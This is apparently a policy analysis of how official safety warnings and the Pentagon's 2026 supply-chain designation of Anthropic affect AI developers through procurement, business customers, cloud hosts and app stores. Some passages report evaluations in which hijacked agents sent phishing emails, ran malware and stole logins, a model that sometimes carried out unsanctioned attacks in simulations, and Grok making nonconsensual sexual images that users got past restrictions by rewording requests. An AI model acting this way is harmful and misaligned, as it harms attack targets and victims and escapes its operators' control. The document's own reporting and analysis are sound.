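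Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to deal with deceptive, intentional subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk merely for being willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her.

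On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also consider this one more promising than most.

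### Could a failed safety test justify an exclusion?

After an official warning, an agency could stop buying a model and choose another vendor under ordinary procurement rules. It needs firmer legal grounds to label the developer a security risk or stop contractors from using the model.

A proper evaluation would fix several weaknesses in the Pentagon's case. The evidence would exist before the decision, whereas Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The developer could see the results and reply. Testers could also check whether an extra safeguard solves the problem, which would help the agency decide whether a less intrusive measure is available. CAISI's silence need not prevent this, since the agency has to show its evidence to the developer, not to the public.

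The D.C. Circuit did not require much evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a possible military operation. Judge Lin's account makes both look weaker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. If the court found this evidence sufficient, it should also accept hundreds of documented test runs.

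Some bad test results fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk better than others. CAISI's finding that outsiders could easily hijack DeepSeek-based agents seems to fit FASCSA well, because a person could manipulate the product and disrupt the agency's work. It might even fit Section 3252 if the likely hijacker is a hostile state. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations is a less clear fit, since the model may have done this without anyone manipulating it. The finding that Astra can break into a defended network fits worst, because the danger is to other people's networks and the agency's own copy may be working as intended.

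No court has ruled on a designation like these. But an agency could probably respond to a warning about harm to outsiders only by using its ordinary freedom to buy something else, which hurts the developer much less than a designation does.

### How much government business is worth

Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in a Reuters report carried by Mint. The figure may understate the company's earlier reliance on government, because agencies had begun to leave in February.

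Consider a hypothetical developer that has annual revenue of $50bn and would gain $500m by releasing a model now instead of a month later. If government contracts make up 1% of its revenue, losing all of them for a year would cost it $500m in sales and somewhat less in profit. Even if it were sure to lose them, that would barely justify a month's delay. If it thought the chance was 50%, it would release the model.

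Other developers may depend more on government customers. SpaceX, for example, told investors in a filing that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. A warning that influenced only government buyers would put more pressure on such a company than on one that sells mostly to private firms.

However, Anthropic expected to lose far more than its government contracts. It told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company would need annual sales of $200bn for 1% of its revenue to equal even $2bn, so most of the feared loss must have come from contractors and other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug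 Administration.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to give the court a high estimate, and the estimate covered Hegseth's ban on all dealings, which Lin later struck down. Government lawyers pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in place by then. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised a record sum on the stock market in November, with the FASCSA designation still in force. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had cost it billions in business.

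The effect on other buyers probably matters more than the lost government sales, at least for Anthropic. But many of those buyers were reacting to a legal threat. A contractor could think Claude was safe and still drop it to protect a Pentagon contract. A published safety warning would inform contractors about the model without threatening them legally, so the reaction would probably be smaller.

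Government agencies can also weaken an official warning by using the developer's models. In April, weeks after officials called Anthropic a security risk, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the company's Mythos model. Those reports gave outside buyers good reason to doubt that the government considered the company dangerous. Buyers would have similar reason to doubt a safety warning about a model if the agencies closest to its testers kept using it.

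The pressure also failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction, even though the company lost contracts and faced a possible loss of billions. Anthropic had argued that removing them would contradict its founding purpose. Giving way might not have helped much either, because Lin read the Pentagon's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by accepting the terms on 27 February. Hegseth had also called his decision final in his post. A developer has little financial reason to concede if it expects the punishment to continue regardless.

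### Making contracts depend on a safety review

Agencies could instead tell developers their purchasing conditions before a model is released. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government screen frontier models for cyberattack and weapons-development capabilities before release and withhold contracts from developers whose models fail. The broadcaster CNA reported that the rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. CAISI would lead work on the requirements. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, which would move the scheme from purchasing conditions towards binding orders.

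This design avoids some of the problems of the Anthropic designation. A developer that failed the review could fix its model and regain access to government contracts, so it could avoid most of the loss. Large rivals would face the same review, so waiting would put a developer at less of a disadvantage. The condition would also be easier to defend legally than Hegseth's post if Congress wrote it into law, with notice and a right to reply.

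The government market is small, and a developer that earns less than 1% of its revenue from agencies might prefer losing those sales to delaying a release. The condition would put more pressure on developers if it also covered the products that contractors use on government work. But contractors would then have to trace every model inside their software, and they were already struggling to do this for one company's models.

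The criteria for failing a model are also unclear. Agencies want models with strong cyber abilities for defence, so a rule against dangerous capabilities could exclude the models they most want. A review of safeguards makes more sense, but the government often buys a different version from the one sold to the public. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitoring system that records risk scores but cannot intervene. Reviewers would have to test both versions, because otherwise a developer could pass with its government version while selling a public version with poor safeguards, or fail because of a public version that no agency uses.

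Finally, the scheme would give the reviewers a lot of power over individual companies. CAISI is a small unit, and former officials say its staff already report informally to a White House office. An administration that was willing to exclude a developer over its restrictions on surveillance might also be tempted to influence which models pass. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make this harder, but the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that a company could not count on the courts to correct a decision justified by national security.

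## Business customers

Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so how much an official warning costs the company depends mostly on its private customers, who are free to ignore the warning. In 2026 some businesses cut their contracts with a developer the government had attacked, while others competed for access to a model that financial supervisors had warned them about. How businesses responded depended a lot on who would suffer the harm.

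### How a company acts on a warning

The people who choose a model for a company often differ from those who check whether it is safe. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave evidence to a congressional investigation into Chinese AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. A warning is more likely to matter in the security review, which covers what data the model can access and what its agents can change.

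A reviewer who takes the warning seriously may still approve the model. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, verifies the model files, and uses several overlapping guardrails. Precautions like these may remove much of the danger to the customer, and they cost the developer almost nothing.

If precautions are not enough, the company can take the model off its list of approved products. The harder task is finding everywhere the model is used. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* describes how Claude had spread through many companies without any central decision. Developers connected it to their own tools, consultants used it in their work, and other suppliers built it into software that the companies had bought for a different purpose.

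Contract terms affect how soon the developer loses money. A customer that has committed to a year's spending may have to keep paying for a model it no longer uses, unless the contract lets it leave early. Before signing, worried customers can ask for the right to terminate unilaterally, as some potential partners did after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

| Response | What the company has to do | What the developer loses |
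|---|---|---|
| Add precautions | Limit the model's access and check its output | Little or nothing |
| Refuse one model | Take it off the approved list and find where staff use it | The extra revenue from that model |
| Demand exit rights | Negotiate before signing or renewing | Certainty about future revenue |
| Shrink the contract | Move some work elsewhere or drop it | Part of the customer's spending |
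| Move to a rival | Replace and retest every use | The whole account |

### Risks to the buyer and risks to outsiders

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered risks both to companies that use a model and to everyone else. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

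In simulated hijacking tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In real use, much of that damage would fall on the business customer running the agent.

When the model complied with malicious requests, it mostly endangered outsiders, such as the target of a cyberattack planned with its help. A company whose employees use the model to summarise invoices might never notice the problem. A company that offers the model to the public through a chatbot has more reason to worry, because strangers could misuse a chatbot that carries the company's name.

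Even a company that cares about outsiders has little incentive to drop a model on its own. Suppose it saves $1m a year by using a model that also helps attackers. If it drops the model, it loses the $1m, but attackers can still use the model and outsiders are no safer. Outsiders would benefit only if enough customers left to make the developer change the model, and each customer would prefer the others to bear the cost of leaving. Insurers or courts could change this by making customers pay for harm to outsiders.

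Refusing a model also does not protect a company from other people who use it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Banning DeepSeek from its own offices would not have made a bank any harder to attack this way.

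### What Anthropic's customers did in March 2026

The Pentagon's designation also put customers at risk of losing their own government business if they used Claude. When Anthropic sued in March, three of its executives gave the court sworn statements about the effect on sales. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports what each of them claimed.

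Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described the individual cases. One customer paused a $15m contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10m to $5m, saying that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to more spending on Claude. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180m in total with financial institutions. Anthropic lost more than $100m of expected business from the partner that switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. If none of these cases overlap, they add up to roughly $300m.

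Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated the risk to the whole company's revenue in a declaration quoted in the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers believed that the government had banned Claude only from work for the Pentagon, Rao thought hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If many believed that they could lose government contracts by having any dealings with Anthropic, the loss would be much larger, including 50–100% of the revenue from defence contractors. He arrived at a figure of "multiple billions" after allowing for how likely each customer was to take the wider view.

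Rao's two estimates are for the same model and the same government action, and differ only in what customers believed the law required. Most of the feared loss was therefore a reaction to legal risk. Rao also said an investor had told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's companies about their use of Claude.

Anthropic submitted these statements as a party to the case, and it had no reason to describe customers who renewed their contracts without concern. But the executives were testifying under oath, and the government did not dispute some of the main claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that defence contractors had begun reassessing their reliance on Anthropic, and that many were looking to end it. Trade associations for government contractors also told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships,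 though they had their own interest in the case because they feared similar treatment.

The financial technology company's reaction may be a better guide than the defence contractors' to how customers would respond to an ordinary safety warning. The company apparently kept using Claude but became nervous about depending on it. An official warning could cause similar unease about a supplier, even without legal consequences. The effect would probably be smaller, because the designation came with public attacks from the president and the defence secretary.

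### Why growth does not show that the designation was free

Anthropic's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a year, rose very fast during this period. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on 3 March that the run rate had passed $19bn, up from $9bn at the end of 2025 and about $14bn a few weeks earlier. Anthropic put it at over $30bn on 6 April and over $47bn in May.

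A company's run rate can far exceed the money it has collected. In the month Bloomberg reported Anthropic's run rate as $19bn, Rao told the court that the company had earned a little over $5bn in total since it began selling its models. A run rate of $19bn means about $1.6bn a month, and Anthropic had only just reached that level.

Anthropic's run rate had more than doubled in about two months, mostly before the designation, because customers wanted the products. This growth doesn't show that the designation cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody can observe what the company would have earned without it.

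Anthropic's revenue run rate doubled in eight weeks, so an outsider could easily have missed a large loss from the designation. Suppose the designation cost Anthropic $2bn between March and December, which is $200m a month, or $2.4bn on an annual basis. Without it, the run rate in early April would have been about $32.4bn instead of $30bn.

The April and May figures also cover a period when the March injunction was already protecting Anthropic. Lost deals can take time to show up in revenue. A customer that refuses to sign in March does not reduce that month's revenue, but Anthropic might have earned money from that customer for years.

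The growth rules out the worst predictions about customers in general. Most evidently stayed, or new ones more than replaced those that left. If Anthropic had more demand than computing capacity, it may have lost very little when a customer left, since it could sell the capacity to another customer.

By October, Anthropic was still describing the damage as a possibility. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. Anthropic also said the June export controls could hurt its reputation with customers. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so this wording is weak evidence of an actual loss.

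### Chinese models after CAISI's findings

DeepSeek is a closer test of how businesses respond to an official warning, because American businesses could lawfully keep using its models after CAISI criticised them in an evaluation. They were already adopting Chinese models quickly, and CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That increase came before the evaluation, so it cannot show how buyers responded.

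By August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many models and measures them in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Its customers can switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price, so the 60% probably overstates the share among large companies tied to one supplier. The figure also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded on 20 November that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy", and that much of this use was hard to track.

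Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes how the three companies in the investigation used Chinese models. Airbnb had put Alibaba models into its customer support, Anysphere had built its main coding model on one from Moonshot AI, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families.

This evidence doesn't prove that buyers ignored CAISI. Adoption might have grown even faster without its evaluation, and a company could have taken the findings about DeepSeek seriously and chosen an Alibaba model instead. CAISI's later work on Chinese models mostly compared their abilities with those of American models, so a security reviewer could learn little from it about how easily an agent can be hijacked. When CAISI's parent institute identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, some buyers could have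 read that as a recommendation.

Price is a large part of the explanation. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the committees' report. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. These findings can both be true, because a model that costs a tenth as much per token but needs 15 times as many tokens to finish a task would cost 50% more for that task. The findings also compare different models a year apart, and neither includes the cost of running a model privately.

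A warning does not remove the other advantages of open weights. A company can train the model further on its own data and keep that data on its own machines. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee acknowledged that companies also wanted alternatives to a small number of proprietary suppliers. A business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June might reasonably be drawn to a model that its supplier cannot cut off.

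The committees gave buyers few specific reasons to stop. Uren calls their account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because they warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems but identified few such problems. A company that already treats the model's output as untrusted would learn little from that warning.

The committees compared the situation with earlier warnings about Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE products threatened American networks, but some telephone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying them because they were affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5bn programme to remove them. An AI model may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Customers of that product may not realise a warning applies to them.

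Open weights leave customers with little power over the developer. A company that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model pays DeepSeek nothing, so DeepSeek loses no revenue when the company stops using it. Customers that pay to use the developer's own servers have more influence. Large companies may also have more influence if they use models under some newer Chinese licences, which require them to negotiate separate agreements.

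### Banks and Claude Mythos

Banks have to take a supervisor's message more seriously than DoorDash has to take a report from CAISI, because a supervisor can examine a bank, criticise its controls and demand changes. In April 2026, several supervisors and finance officials warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

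Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with American bank chiefs. On 29 April Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) emailed technology, security and risk officers at banks and insurers. Reuters' *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks* reports that the email named Mythos and said such models sharply reduced the time available to deal with a vulnerability. In May the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to speed up their technology fixes. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that American regulators had set no formal expectations by then.

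OSFI told Reuters that its focus was how institutions manage the risks of using the technology, "not the technology itself." It did not present its warning as a reason to boycott Anthropic. The supervisors mainly wanted banks to find and repair their own weaknesses sooner. Mythos could help them do that, so the warnings gave banks a reason to want it.

Banks wanted access to Mythos. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported on 20 April that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had access. People familiar with the matter said that Bank of America and Citigroup did too. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that "everyone is trying to gain access", although he agreed that Anthropic should limit it for now. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Euro zone banks were still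 excluded in July.

UK AISI's findings may have increased demand for Mythos. In an open letter on 15 April, the British government said the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had previously assessed. A bank's security team could read that as a description of what the model would do for them. Such a customer has a negative L in the rule for the developer's decision, because the warning brings the developer business. The banks' complaints also put pressure on Anthropic to give more of them access while it was restricting the release for safety reasons.

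Mythos is an unusual case, though, because its dangerous ability was also useful for defence. Anthropic had kept the model from the public, so a bank with access could hope to fix its own security flaws before attackers had anything as good. A bank would have no similar reason to want a model that made biological weapons easier to build, so a warning about one would probably not change what it bought.

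Supervisors could have more influence over banks' own use of AI. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October, American and European bank regulators were examining AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. A supervisor could ask a bank to explain why it relies on an agent that failed a government hijacking test. The bank would then have to consider the test result, and might well change models. The supervisor would need to raise the question publicly if it wanted to influence developers and other buyers as well. OSFI's April email was private, and the agency published a bulletin on AI only in July, after Reuters sent it questions.

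### Keeping the older model

Even when a customer acts on a warning, the developer may lose very little revenue, because the customer can refuse the new model and keep paying for the old one, which its staff have already tested and built into their work. If PYMNTS is right about how deeply companies embed these models, keeping the old model will often be much cheaper than moving to a rival.

Suppose a customer pays $8m a year for a developer's older model and would pay $10m for the new one. If the customer refuses the new model for a year and keeps the older one, the developer loses $2m, a fifth of what it would lose if the customer moved to a rival. Delaying the new model by a month to fix the flaw would cost the developer about $167,000 in sales to this customer, so even a refusal gives it some reason to wait.

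The same change weakens the warning in the earlier invented example, where a developer stood to gain $500m by releasing now and expected to lose $120m from business customers. If those customers would refuse only the new model, and that loss shrinks to a fifth, or $24m, the total expected loss across all audiences falls from $685m to $589m. The developer would still delay if delaying avoided every loss, but delaying now has to avoid about 85% of the losses to be worthwhile, up from 73%.

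Staying with an older model can be sensible when a newer one puts the buyer at risk. CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 to be the most secure of the three models it tested, although V3.1 was newer and performed better. But the customer's choice makes almost no difference when a model endangers people who don't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model UK AISI tested, could not break into the simulated network, but a company that stays with it is still exposed to attackers who use Astra.

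When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models stayed online, so customers could go back to one of them without changing supplier. A developer can keep its customers this way while a new model is unavailable, but perhaps only for a few months. If a customer's competitors gain a clear advantage from newer models, the customer will eventually have to accept the new version or look elsewhere. The developer can force that choice sooner by retiring the old model.

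A warning about the developer's own conduct is harder to avoid by switching to an older model. If a testing body found that a company had hidden bad results or failed to protect customer data, the company's older models would be under suspicion too. The Pentagon applied its designation to Anthropic as a supplier, so a contractor worried about it gained nothing by going back to an older version of Claude.

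## Cloud hosts and app stores

In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A business that acts on an official warning can cancel only its own contract, but any of these three companies could stop selling a model to all of its cloud customers at once. Apple and Google have similar power over phone apps. In 2025 and 2026, however, these firms mostly did only what the law or their own rules required.

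### What hosts and stores control

A cloud host rents out the computers on which a developer trains and runs its models. It also lists models in a catalogue, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so customers can add them to their existing accounts. The host bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. An app store decides whether to list an app and can reject updates.

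| What the firm controls | What a refusal does | How the developer can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Leaves the developer short of machines for all its models | Find another supplier with spare capacity |
| Place in a model catalogue | Stops sales of the model through that host | Sell access directly |
| Billing | Makes customers set up a separate account | Bill them itself |
| Place in an app store | Stops new downloads or updates | Send users to its website |

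Anthropic's sales were $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026. If 48% of that came through the hosts, they brought in almost $1.9bn a month, about six times the roughly $300m of lost or disrupted business that Anthropic's executives described to the court in March.

A developer can recover some of these sales by selling directly to customers, which also saves the host's fee. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar customers spent on Claude through them, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The share may be higher now, because Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7bn in the first half of 2026.

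Suppose customers spend $600m a month on a developer's models through one host, which keeps 16%, so the developer receives $504m. If the host drops the models and 60% of the spending moves to the developer's own service, the developer receives $360m and pays no fee. Its monthly revenue falls by $144m, or about 29%. If 84% of the spending moved, it would lose nothing apart from the cost of serving those customers itself. The move could take months, though, since a large company may need a new contract and another security review.

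Losing computing power would damage a developer more than any other refusal of service, because a website cannot replace it. Cloud hosts are also the least likely to refuse, since they have guaranteed income to protect. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5bn with Google through 2033, $110bn with Amazon through 2036 and $44.9bn with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. A host that withheld its machines would put that income at risk and probably face a lawsuit. It would also harm every Claude model, including those the warning did not cover.

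In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $500m by releasing immediately, and there was a 2% chance that the cloud host would cause it a $10bn loss. A loss that large makes sense only if the host withdraws computing power. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the host drops the model from its catalogue for a month, at a cost of $144m. The expected loss from the host falls from $200m to $14.4m, and the total across all audiences falls from $685m to $499.4m. That is slightly less than the $500m gain, so the developer would now release. The host's effect on the decision in this example therefore depends almost entirely on whether the developer believes there is a small chance of a very large loss.

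App stores have less influence over a developer that sells mainly to businesses than over one that sells mainly to consumers. Anthropic earned $789m from subscriptions in 2025, about 17% of its revenue, and subscribers can also use Claude in a web browser.

American courts have also started to loosen Google's control of Android apps. Since 22 July 2026, a court order has required Google to share its American app listings with competing Android stores. But downloads from those listings still go through Google Play, so an app that Google removed would presumably disappear from the competing stores too, unless the developer supplied it to them separately.

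### Suppliers, rivals and shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Each relationship gives them a different reason to act on a warning or ignore it.

A host that owns shares in the developer would lose money by damaging it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports from the amended filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the November share sale. Each $1 change in the share price is worth about $1.9bn to Amazon. If dropping a Claude model pushed the price down 1% from $78, Amazon would lose about $1.5bn on paper, more than four times the fees it and Google together collected on Claude sales in 2025.

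Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot vote down a release as shareholders. They have much more influence over Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

The hosts compete with Anthropic, so they could benefit from a warning about Claude. Google, for example, could direct worried customers to Gemini. Anthropic warned investors that the hosts might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. A host could respond to a warning by moving a rival's model down its catalogue without announcing why.

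Competition concerns also make it awkward for a host to refuse a model openly. Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny, and a host that dropped a rival's model would have to show that safety was the real reason. An official warning would help it show this, particularly if it applied the same standard to its own models. Hosts can also prompt warnings themselves. Amazon's researchers reported the bypass that, according to Anthropic, led to the June directive.

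A host can also take the milder step of selling the model only to customers it has checked. NDTV Profit reports that customer verification varies with how people access Claude, and that this could limit Anthropic's ability to keep out malicious users. After a warning about cyberattacks, stricter checks would reduce the danger and probably cost the host much less than removing the model.

### Microsoft's reading of the designation

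The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March 2026 showed how cloud hosts respond to a government statement with limited legal reach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military. If they had followed Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, the company would have lost its main sales partners and much of its computing power.

Amodei pointed out that the formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. The privacy association IAPP had not seen the letter when it published *Thought for the week*, but it agreed that the order was narrow if Anthropic had described it correctly.

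Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company "can continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to O'Brien and Toropin's (2026) *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, GitHub and its model catalogue for everyone except the Defense Department. Google and Amazon also kept selling it outside defence work. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that spokespeople for all three told CNBC this, although none had issued a public statement.

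Lockheed Martin, by contrast, said it would follow the direction of the president and the Pentagon and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Each company seems to have chosen the response that suited its business. Lockheed had a lot of military business to protect and little to lose by dropping Claude, whereas Microsoft earned money from Claude and could separate its defence customers from the rest.

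Microsoft's reading of procurement law probably also helped Anthropic keep other customers. A small company that could not afford its own legal review could see that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the law and that Microsoft was still selling Claude. A host that keeps a model in its catalogue after a safety warning may reassure customers in the same way, even if it has not examined the safety evidence.

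The hosts kept selling Claude despite a designation backed by law and by the president, so they seem unlikely to drop a model because of a nonbinding warning. But the designation did not rest on a finding that Claude was unsafe. Microsoft's lawyers had to decide what the law allowed, and keeping Claude did not expose Microsoft's other customers to new danger. A host might be more cautious if the government found that outsiders could easily hijack a model running inside its customers' systems. It could limit the model to low-risk uses, or at least pass the warning on to those customers.

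### The DeepSeek app

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to the DeepSeek app because it sent users' chat histories, uploaded files and location data to servers in China. European data protection law, the GDPR, allows such transfers if the EU has found the other country's protections adequate or the company provides suitable safeguards. The EU has made no such finding about China. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that the transfers broke Article 46(1) of the GDPR because DeepSeek had not shown that it had suitable safeguards.

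On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or remove its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. It had no office in the EU, and Notebookcheck's *Ban impending* (2025) notes that enforcement against a foreign company is hard. On 27 June Kamp turned to Apple and Google, which have European subsidiaries.

She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform. Apple and Google had to review her notice promptly and decide what to do, but the notice was not an order to remove the app.

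The notice still had more legal weight than a typical warning about an AI model. Under Article 16(3), a notice can establish that a platform knows about illegal content, and a platform that knows and does nothing can become liable for it. This applies only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A dispute over Chinese surveillance powers and DeepSeek's safeguards arguably needs such an examination, so the stores had a plausible reason to think they could refuse without becoming liable.

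Both stores refused, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The office planned to complain through the stores' own procedures under Article 20 and said it could then begin dispute settlement under Article 21. The stores would decide the complaint themselves, and a dispute settlement body cannot impose a binding decision on them.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be deciding complex privacy disputes, and notes that an app could be treated as illegal in one EU country but not in another. Apple and Google would face a harder version of this problem after a disputed safety test. If UK AISI found a model dangerous and the developer published its own tests in reply, the stores would have to decide which tests to believe, unless they waited for a binding order.

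DeepSeek had disappeared from both stores in Italy earlier in 2025, after the Italian regulator raised similar concerns. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek faces yet another country-wide ban* does not say whether the stores or DeepSeek removed it, so the Italian case is weak evidence that a store will act on a regulator's request. Removing the app in Germany would have achieved only part of what Kamp wanted, because Germans could still have used DeepSeek in a web browser and sent the same data to China.

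### Grok and the sexualised images

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem.

The senators called the images "harmful and likely illegal", but they based their demand mainly on the stores' own rules. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) quotes their argument that Apple's terms bar content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy". They also appealed to the companies' interests, warning that inaction "would undermine your claims in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to the letter quoted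 in Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. Apple and Google rely on that claim to defend their control over apps.

Apple did not remove either app and said nothing publicly at the time, but it described its actions in a letter to the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After another round of submissions, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected Grok's submission again, warned that it could remove the app, and eventually approved a later version.

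Much less is known about what Google did. Its rules also prohibit apps that help people create nonconsensual sexual content, and a senior director of trust and safety at the company repeated this in August (Aquino, 2026).

In January xAI restricted image editing to paying subscribers, limited edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. Apple called the final version substantially improved.

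Apple was not the only source of pressure. Officials around the world had been criticising X for about a week before the senators' letter, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026). X had already limited image generation for non-paying users, though the standalone Grok app remained open. Even so, Apple's letter describes rejections, then further changes by the developer, then approval, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). This sequence is fairly good evidence that Apple's review changed the product.

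Apple could influence xAI without removing Grok because it controlled the app's updates. Apple told xAI that its changes were inadequate but left it a way to keep Grok in the store. Under the rule for the developer's decision, the avoidable share was high because xAI could avoid nearly all of the threatened loss by fixing the app. Apple also had little technical evidence to weigh, since anyone could see that the images were offensive.

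Apple's rule on offensive content would not obviously cover a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Apple might need a new rule before it could act on a warning like UK AISI's about Astra, and it would then have to explain why that rule applied to Astra and not to other security tools.

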